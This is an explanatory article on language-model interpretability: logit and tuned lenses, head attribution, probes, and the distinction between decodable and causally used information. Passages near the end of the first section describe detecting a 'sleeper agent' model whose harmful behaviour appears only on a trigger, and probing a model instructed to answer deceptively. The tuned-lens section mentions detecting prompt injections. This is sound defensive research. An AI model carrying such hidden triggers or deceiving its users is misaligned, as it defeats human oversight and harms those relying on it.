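# Logit lens, attention head attribution and truthfulness probes: what each reveals about language models

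## How a language model builds a prediction, and what counts as using information

The logit lens, attention head attribution and truthfulness probes are techniques for examining what happens inside a language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through billions of multiplications and additions, and the intermediate numbers, called activations, are unlabeled. Each technique turns some of them into something a person can read. The logit lens gives a ranked list of words, attention head attribution gives a score for one component, and a truthfulness probe gives a verdict of "true" or "false".

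A classifier may recover a fact from a language model's activations even though no later step in the model's computation depends on that fact. A readable result therefore leaves open whether the model uses the information. To see how a model can contain information it doesn't use, one needs to know roughly how it arrives at a prediction.

### From tokens to a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for looking inside models. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned during training. It then keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and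 every layer adds something to it. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the view of the transformer that most later work relies on. In this view, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of this sum as input, computes a result, and adds it to the stream. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

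A layer normally has two parts. The first, the attention block, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. For the current token, each head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, which sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes it through the head's own matrices, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Separate matrices determine where a head takes information from and what it copies. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour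 in which heads route information and MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve facts.

Modern models also rescale the vector before each block and again before the output. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

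After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, since only the differences between logits matter. The model computes a prediction at every position in the text. To write a sentence, it picks a token from the prediction at the last position, appends it to the input, and runs again.

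### Why addition matters

Because every component adds its output to the same vector, the final state has a simple form:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write the logits as a sum with one term per head, one per MLP block and one for the embedding. If the logit for "Rome" is 7, for example, the embedding might contribute 1, one head 4, an MLP block 3 and another head −1.

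Normalisation complicates this a little. The model divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so each component's share depends partly on the other components. Researchers usually fix the divisor at its value in the run they are studying, which makes the shares add up correctly. However, the shares then describe only that run, because deleting a head would change both the divisor and the input to every later layer.

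The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives the ranking of tokens the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

Direct logit attribution is the usual way to credit a prediction to attention heads. It multiplies a single head's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much that head adds directly to a token's logit. It does not count any effect the head has through later layers.

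Researchers train a linear probe without using the unembedding matrix. They record activations for statements they know to be true or false and fit a linear classifier to those activations. The truth direction is the direction along which the classifier separates the two groups.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traces both the logit lens and direct logit attribution to the additive residual stream. A truthfulness probe depends less on the architecture, requiring only that the activations of true and false statements fall on different sides of some boundary. This makes it widely applicable, but the method does not establish a link between the truth direction and the model's output.

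### Decodable, read and used

Information is decodable if an outside reader can recover it from the activations. This is a weak claim by itself, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out a linguistic property from the original sentence anyway. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a model's word vectors hold exactly as much information about such a property as the sentence does. Processing cannot create information. A successful linear probe shows more specifically that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. Layers also take their input through weighted sums, so a later layer could read it, but the probe does not show that any layer does.

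A later layer reads the information if changing it in the residual stream changes what that layer computes. To look for this in the weights alone, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix through which one layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer takes its input. If the product is close to zero, the later layer picks up almost nothing of what the earlier one wrote.

Changing information inside a model may change later computation without changing the output. The information counts as used only when changing it changes both.

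A probe can decode information that has no effect on a model's answer. Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds just two numbers, *a* and *b*. The logit for the answer "yes" is 3*a*, and every other logit is fixed at zero. Let *b* be +1 whenever the input statement is true and −1 whenever it is false. A probe that checks the sign of *b* will always identify correctly whether the statement is true, but changing *b* doesn't change any logit. If *a* is 2, the logit for "yes" is 6, and it stays 6 when *b* is set to zero.

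Now suppose a later layer reads the truth value, *b*, and writes 5*b* into a third slot. The unembedding matrix gives that slot no weight, so the logit is still 3*a*.

Correlation causes the most trouble in practice. If *a* equals *b* in every training statement, the probe cannot tell them apart. A standard fit will weight them equally, so the truth direction points along (1, 1). Removing that direction turns the state (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the logit drops from 3 to 0. The model then seems to have relied on truth, but it relied on something else that coincided with truth in that dataset. Only statements for which *a* and *b* differ would expose the mistake.

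*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical criterion for representation, proposed by Harding in 2023, under which a pattern of activation represents something only if the system uses the information to perform a given task. The paper raises the objection that tying representation to a task makes it less general, since a model could represent a fact for one task but not for another. Experimenters would find this tie hard to avoid, because they always measure an intervention's effect on a particular output.

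### Changing the activations on purpose

Ablation means removing a component's output or a direction in the residual stream and seeing how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the model.

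Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, in effect tested the toy case on BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to recover a grammatical property from the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction step, then deleted the direction it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Before the deletion, a classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after.

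Part of speech, by contrast, was decodable at 92%, and deleting it cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property would hurt word prediction. The 94% baseline is high because the input included the word to be predicted. With that word hidden, the baseline was 58%, and deleting phrase beginnings lowered it by about 0.8 of a point. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers had already processed the phrase boundaries, so the finding concerns only whether the model uses this information at one place.

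Accuracy measures only whether the model ranked the right word first. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare whole distributions. For each token, they divide its probability before the change by its probability after and take the logarithm. They then average these values, weighting each by the token's probability before the change. Identical distributions score zero. A shift from 90/10 to 50/50 between two tokens scores about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In the BERT experiment, deleting phrase beginnings gave a divergence of 0.01 and deleting part of speech gave 3.21.

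Real models can also contain information that later layers read without much effect on the answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent one still open. The depth of nesting could be decoded from the residual stream, but removing it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link back to the open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. But intervening on the directions for depth and distance in the vectors from which the head computes its attention weights did have an effect. The attention head therefore probably reads these directions, even though the model can get the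 answer right without them. These models are tiny, with one head per layer, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

A truth probe can pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. They then ranked the directions by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing directions that ranked high in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions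 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% and mostly changed the probe's own reading. Removing random directions flipped 1%.

The gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9% when Tiwari and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds. The probe-only directions therefore have some effect, and the two groups are less distinct than in the headline figures. Tiwari and colleagues used KL divergence to check for side effects. It averaged 0.11 nats for the shared directions, so the ablation is unlikely to have simply broken the model.

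Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, then running the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation swapped in. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the landmark. The prompts share their grammar and general subject, so the swap preserves information about both, which zeroing the activation would not.

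The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting one from a failing run into a working one tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with small logic circuits that the two tests can disagree. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one fixes the output, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

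This is why an ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence than it looks. If the toy model's logit were instead three times the larger of *a* and a spare copy of *a*, and both were 2, zeroing *a* would leave the logit at 6, even though the answer depends entirely on the information they both carry. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about the BERT method, where unchanged performance may mean that the information was redundant.

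Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, used it on small transformers trained to follow chains of relations from one entity to another. At each step the model selects the next relation in the input. When they replaced the activations of the relation due for selection with those the same token has after the model has dealt with it, the share of correct steps fell to 9.4%. Adding one direction, the average difference between the "ready" and "already dealt with" states, brought it back to 93.8%. A random direction of equal length left it at 9.4%. The input token never changed, so the steering restored the model's ability to act on a relation that was already in the text.

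### What each kind of study can show

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide interpretability methods into those that observe a model and those that intervene on it. The logit lens, direct logit attribution and a probe's score on held-out examples are all readouts, which belong to the first group. A readout can establish at most what information can be decoded from the model's activations, or what a component adds directly to a logit.

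The usual measure for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. If three true statements score 5, 4 and 1 and two false ones score 3 and 0, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold that separates "true" from "false", so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still mislabel most statements if that threshold is badly chosen.

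A transfer test applies a trained probe to data unlike its training set. It can show that the probe relied on a coincidence in its training examples, like that of *a* and *b* above. Passing the test makes it more likely that the probe tracks the intended property, but is little evidence that the model uses that property. In the bracket models, the depth probe still ranked positions in roughly the right order on longer and more deeply nested strings, though its depth estimates were poor. Yet removing depth did not worsen the models' predictions.

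Interventions give evidence about whether a model uses information, and the gap between what can be recovered and what is used varies from model to model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method could recover what category a thing belongs to in four models. Changing the recovered directions moderately affected the output of two Llama models but often had little effect on Qwen3 14B.

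A component's effect on the output does not by itself show what the component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use an example from neuroscience to separate causal relevance from causal role. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, because this upsets other circuits that depend on the region. After permanent damage to the same region, however, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component is thought to perform, and which quantities should change, and in which direction, if that is right.

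*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows why it is worth predicting whether an intervention will help or hurt. The paper studies a phase in training during which a small model does worse than chance at choosing between names. One proposed cause was a decodable direction that marks whether a name has appeared before. If that direction caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the researchers subtracted the direction once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. The direction did affect accuracy, but the proposed explanation of its role was wrong.

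Researchers can test a technique by choosing or building a model whose hidden content they already know, then checking whether the technique finds it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which MacDiarmid and others studied a "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. They took the average difference in activations between two versions of a few generic exchanges, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The resulting direction identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could check every classification, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. MacDiarmid and others attribute the high score to triggered and normal activations being so far apart that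 many different directions would have separated them. A direction can therefore score almost perfectly even if the harmful behaviour does not depend on it.

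## The logit lens and the tuned lens as readouts of each layer

The logit lens turns the residual stream after any layer into a ranked list of possible next tokens. If h_l is the vector after layer l and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the probabilities are

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. Each token has its own row of W_U (a column in papers that transpose the matrix), and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised vector. Every token position has its own vector at every layer, so a 48-layer model processing ten tokens yields 480 such lists.

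Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with row (1, 0) for "Paris" and row (0, 1) for "Rome", and ignore normalisation. If the state after a middle layer is (0.5, 1), the logits are 0.5 and 1, and softmax gives Paris a probability of 38%. Later layers add (2.5, 0), which changes the state to (3, 1) and raises the probability of Paris to 88%. If the state had a third number and both rows gave it zero weight, it would not change either percentage, although a later attention head might depend on it.

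At the last layer, the formula is the model's own output calculation, so the readout should match the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt. The check is useful because common software returns the last state already normalised, so applying the full formula normalises it twice. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report that an earlier version of their study contained this error. The readout then agreed with the model's actual top token in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After they fixed the error, agreement was 96% to 100%.

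### The first readings of GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. The post examines the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each residual stream vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 as the test text.

Readouts from very early layers were either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice usually ranked near the top, and later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". The readouts converged on GPT-2's output whether or not it was correct. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" and then a comma, though the abstract continues with "billion".

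After a single layer, the readout was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, which puzzled nostalgebraist. The vector at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, so one might expect the early layers to look like the input and to change gradually. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance and suggested measuring from the input as well. Measured that way, the jump was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

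The other puzzle was a text in which "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers, so the model must have kept the information somewhere until then. At the position of the first "plasma", the word ranked unusually high through the layers, and nostalgebraist suggested that this might be how rare words stay available for copying. A readout at the predicting position would not show information still stored at an earlier position.

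A model could rotate its vector at every layer, undo the rotation at the end and make exactly the same predictions, but the logit lens would then return gibberish for the layers in between. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

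### Why the logit lens can fail

Some models depart from these tendencies. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, question the logit lens's assumption that the remaining layers add nothing. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, zero is a poor estimate of their contribution. In the Paris example, if later layers always add about (2, 0), a middle state of (0.5, 1) becomes about (2.5, 1). The model then gives Paris a probability of about 82%, but the logit lens gives it 38%.

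Coordinates can also drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, Belrose and colleagues found that a few coordinates with very large variance appear at one layer and persist in later ones, and that the way the other coordinates vary together changes steadily with depth.

As a result, the lens favours some tokens regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large body of text, doing the same for the model's output, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

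The logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by inserting a trained step before the unembedding:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l converts layer l's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector b_l approximates what the later layers add on average. Together they form an affine map, which the paper calls a translator. In the toy case, setting b_l to (2, 0) raises the reading of (0.5, 1) to 82%. If a layer stored the evidence for Paris and Rome in the opposite order, A_l could swap the two numbers back.

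Each layer has its own translator, and the model stays fixed during training. Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, averaged over ordinary text. The target is the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, so learning facts about language that the model lacks doesn't reduce a translator's loss. Every translator starts as the identity, which makes the lens initially the same as the logit lens. Each then trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens. Training a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

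The tests covered models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families, as well as GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model tested. Across these models, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased towards particular tokens. A translator fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss in performance. Translators trained on the LLaMA 13B base model also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it.

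Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to hijack a model. The AUROC was at or near 1 on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method that measured how unusual the middle layer's activations were did equally well on those five.

### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A lens could match the model's final output by relying on features of the activations that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with causal basis extraction. They measure the influence of a direction in the residual stream as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after mean ablation of that direction. The procedure searches for the most influential direction, then repeatedly searches for the most influential direction orthogonal to those already found.

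They then ablated the same directions in the model and measured how much its output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, though even directions with almost no effect on the lens had some effect on the model.

A second test measured how similarly the lens's output and the model's output respond to the same change in an activation. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten directions that most influence the lens's output and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen input. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's probabilities and the model's. The changes agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

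This is better evidence than most readouts have, but it is about averages. A high correlation over thousands of tokens does not establish that "Paris" at layer 20 of one run contributed to that run's answer. Also, because the residual stream is a running sum, a direction that shifts the lens's logits will often shift the model's logits too, even if no later layer reads it.

### The price of matching the final output

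Training a lens to predict the final output makes it less suited to finding intermediate concepts. If a model computes "France" as a step towards "Paris", the translator lowers its loss by turning the state for "France" into a prediction of "Paris". Barez and colleagues cite 2026 results by Gurnee and others in which the tuned lens skipped intermediate steps more than the logit lens did. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses the plain logit lens for this reason, and because it recovered hidden values about as well as the newer Jacobian lens.

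The training target also makes early layers harder to interpret. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English text, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them.

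In the same layers, the logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first, whereas the tuned lens favours common words. Gupta and colleagues attribute this difference to the logit lens decoding early layers badly, which is likely. However, a tuned lens translator that could extract nothing from a layer would minimise its loss by always giving the model's average prediction, in which common words also rank highest. To check for such an artefact, Gupta and colleagues retrained the tuned lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which is evidence against the simplest version of this concern, though only for one word.

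Their activation patching is more informative because it doesn't involve a lens. They took activations from a run in which the model classified a review as positive or negative and put them into a run in which it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. In three of the four models, all except Llama 3 8B, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

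### English in the middle layers

The best-known claim from layer readouts is that multilingual models work in English internally. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese after four worked examples. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents, so the lens gives a probability for each version directly. They avoided the tuned lens because training it to match a Chinese output could erase the signal they were looking for.

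In the first 40 layers of the 80-layer model, the readout was close to uniform over the vocabulary, and neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. The English word, "flower" in this case, had the higher probability from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word did in the last ten layers. Results were similar for the 7B and 13B models and for prompts in German, French and Russian. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

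Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers hold concepts that are independent of any one language but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. A further measurement led them to this view rather than to the conclusion that the model translates into English and back. They calculated how closely the state lines up with the tokens' unembedding vectors, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The figure was around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of the middle-layer state pointed in directions that barely affect the readout.

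Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared readouts across up to 12 models and 27 languages and found that the strength of the English signal depends on both the model and the readout method. The signal was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, two models with more multilingual training. On the same activations, the logit lens gave English more probability than the tuned lens did. A third method, which doesn't use the vocabulary, compared each state with the typical activations for each language and favoured the language of the task over English.

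The tuned lens is biased towards the final output, and the third method is biased towards the language of the input, because its reference activations come from texts in each language. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which is right, because nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one.

An intervention can reveal more. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took texts that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream vector at the last prompt position from the good translation run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they used the vector from a good run on a different text.

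In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the copied vector began to switch the output into English at layers 15 to 16 when the good run's target was English. The control worked just as well, so the vector supplied only the language at that point. It began to supply content at layer 17. On a reading-comprehension task, the matching vector raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the control stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Specific languages other than English settled only around layer 24. The logit lens showed the same order, and the order also held in two other models.

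So the middle layers contain a signal for English that can change the output. At layer 16 this signal was the same for every text, so it is probably not an English draft of the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a run that ends in Chinese has to pass through an English stage.

### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found a similar detour in writing systems. They asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek script. In the last ten layers, the logit lens's top-ranked token was often a piece of the word in Latin letters before the target script appeared. They treat this as a sign of what is decodable rather than direct causal evidence, so they also ran interventions.

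Researchers computed the average difference, at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, between activations for sentences in native script and the same sentences in Latin letters. Adding a moderate amount of this difference during a run switched the output script in either direction while largely preserving the meaning. They also found five attention heads in the later layers that control the choice of script. Replacing these heads' outputs at every generated token with outputs from a run in Devanagari switched Hindi written in Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, while doing the same with five random heads switched none.

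Switching to Latin letters was harder, with a 77% success rate using the same heads. When Gurgurov and colleagues instead zeroed the top ten heads, 20% of the Devanagari outputs turned into Latin script and no Latin outputs turned into Devanagari. They infer that Latin script is the model's default. The heads clearly affect the output script, but none of these interventions removed the Latin word pieces that the lens had found, so it is still unknown whether the model can produce the Devanagari word without them.

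### What a readout leaves undecided

Many studies use the lens only to find the layer at which something happens during a forward pass. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, found that a correct answer takes more layers to settle when the relevant document is in the middle of a long prompt. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), readouts from Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than those from two other models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow and CAT-Thinking differed mainly in the last few layers, where Swallow's readouts shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking's to non-English ones. The paper describes such evidence as suggestive rather than causal. The lens shows when a token becomes readable through one particular matrix, but the model may have determined the answer at an earlier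 layer in another form.

A readable answer may also fail to reach the output. Ruscio and Thompson studied factual questions that models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters got wrong. They counted the right answer as readable if it outscored up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other cities, in the middle layers. By this standard, the right answer was readable in a substantial share of the failures, whether they used the logit lens, a tuned translator or a trained probe. Strengthening the right answer's direction in the final state to the level typical of correct answers fixed the first token in most failures for most models, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

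The opposite case, in which information matters but the lens misses it, is harder to establish. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that logit-lens readability strongly predicts where steering works. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports exceptions in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. On a country-to-capital task, steering Llama-3.1-8B produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Part of this gap may come from how the two figures were measured. The steering score accepts the answer anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens score counts only the very next token and comes from runs without steering.

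The more basic limit, according to Wendler and colleagues, is that a layer's state also contains information for directing attention and for calculations that never become words, all of which is noise in the lens's readout. Even when the lens picks up a concept, such as "flower" on the way to the Chinese word, the readout doesn't show whether that concept is a step in the calculation or a by-product of it. Testing this would require replacing "flower" with another concept in the middle of the run and seeing whether the Chinese word changes to match.

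## Reading what each attention head contributes

The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream at once, so it doesn't show which component contributed a given word. The contributions of attention heads are the easiest to isolate, because each head adds its own vector to the stream and computes it in a few steps.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head multiplies the residual stream vector at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors of often 64 or 128 numbers. To find how much weight the current position *i* gives to position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*:

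a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the key, and the softmax runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, which gives the vector it adds to the residual stream:

o_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

Suppose a head gives one token an attention weight of 0.67. At a weight of 1, that token's value, multiplied by W_O, would raise the logit for "Rome" by 6, and the other tokens' values wouldn't affect that logit. The head then raises the logit by 0.67 × 6, or about 4. If the token's value were zero, the head would add nothing to the logit, although its attention weights would be the same.

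Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and W_O determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separable operations and found a side effect of the separation in one-layer models. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what it writes depends only on "keep", so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

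The attention pattern, the set of weights a_ij, shows which positions a head draws on, and the written vector o_i shows what the head adds. The pattern alone can mislead, because heads often put most of their weight on a default position, such as the first token, when nothing in the text matches. The value vector there tends to be small, so the head writes little. Elhage and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position.

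### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution puts a number on the written vector. Let h be the final residual stream vector, u_t the row of the unembedding matrix for token *t*, and g the learned scale in the final RMSNorm. The norm divides h by its root mean square, s, so the logit is

logit(t) = u_t · (g ∘ h) / s

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Since h is a sum, the right-hand side splits into one term per component. For a component that writes the vector c, the term is

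contribution to logit(t) = u_t · (g ∘ c) / s

The terms add up exactly if s is held at its value from that run. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which can be split among the terms in the same way because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. LayerNorm's learned shift adds one more term that belongs to no component.

Researchers usually compare two candidate answers by replacing u_t with u_right − u_wrong. Take the prompt "Anna and Ben were cooking, and Ben handed the spoon to", where the right name is "Anna" and the wrong one "Ben". Suppose four heads contribute to the gap between them and everything else cancels out:

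3.0 + 2.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 4.0

A gap of 4.0 makes "Anna" about 55 times as likely as "Ben", since e⁴ is about 55. If the first head also attends mainly to "Anna", the two readings together suggest that it copies the name. The third head makes the right answer less likely relative to "Ben", but the gap alone doesn't show whether it lowers the logit for "Anna" or raises the one for "Ben". Looking at the two logits separately does.

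The fourth head's direct contribution of zero is the hardest to interpret. The head may write nothing important, or it may raise both names equally. It may also write information that the first head needs to find "Anna". In that case, deleting the fourth head could remove the first head's 3.0 and cut the gap to 1.0.

The other figures don't predict the effect of a deletion either. Subtracting the second head's 2.5 should leave a gap of 1.5, but if deleting the head also makes the final vector 10% shorter, the model divides by a smaller s and the gap is 1.67. Later components may also change their output to compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

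### Induction heads

Researchers propose a role for a head when it shows a consistent attention pattern and a matching effect on the logits. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues identified in two-layer models without MLP blocks. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's logit.

This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B holds a record that A came before it. The induction head builds its keys from that record. When the current token is A, the induction head's query matches the key at B, and the head copies B. The previous-token head is a real case of the fourth head above. It adds nothing to the logit for B by this route, but without it the key at B would not match the induction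 head's query.

To rule out ordinary word statistics, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that came next in the pattern. They also multiplied the embedding, W_V, W_O and the unembedding to get a matrix that shows how attending to each token changes every logit. Positive eigenvalues of this matrix mean that certain combinations of tokens raise their own logits, as copying requires. They call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

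Analysing the weights this way is much harder in large models with MLP blocks. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). Olsson and colleagues note that heads fall on a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends on a cut-off.

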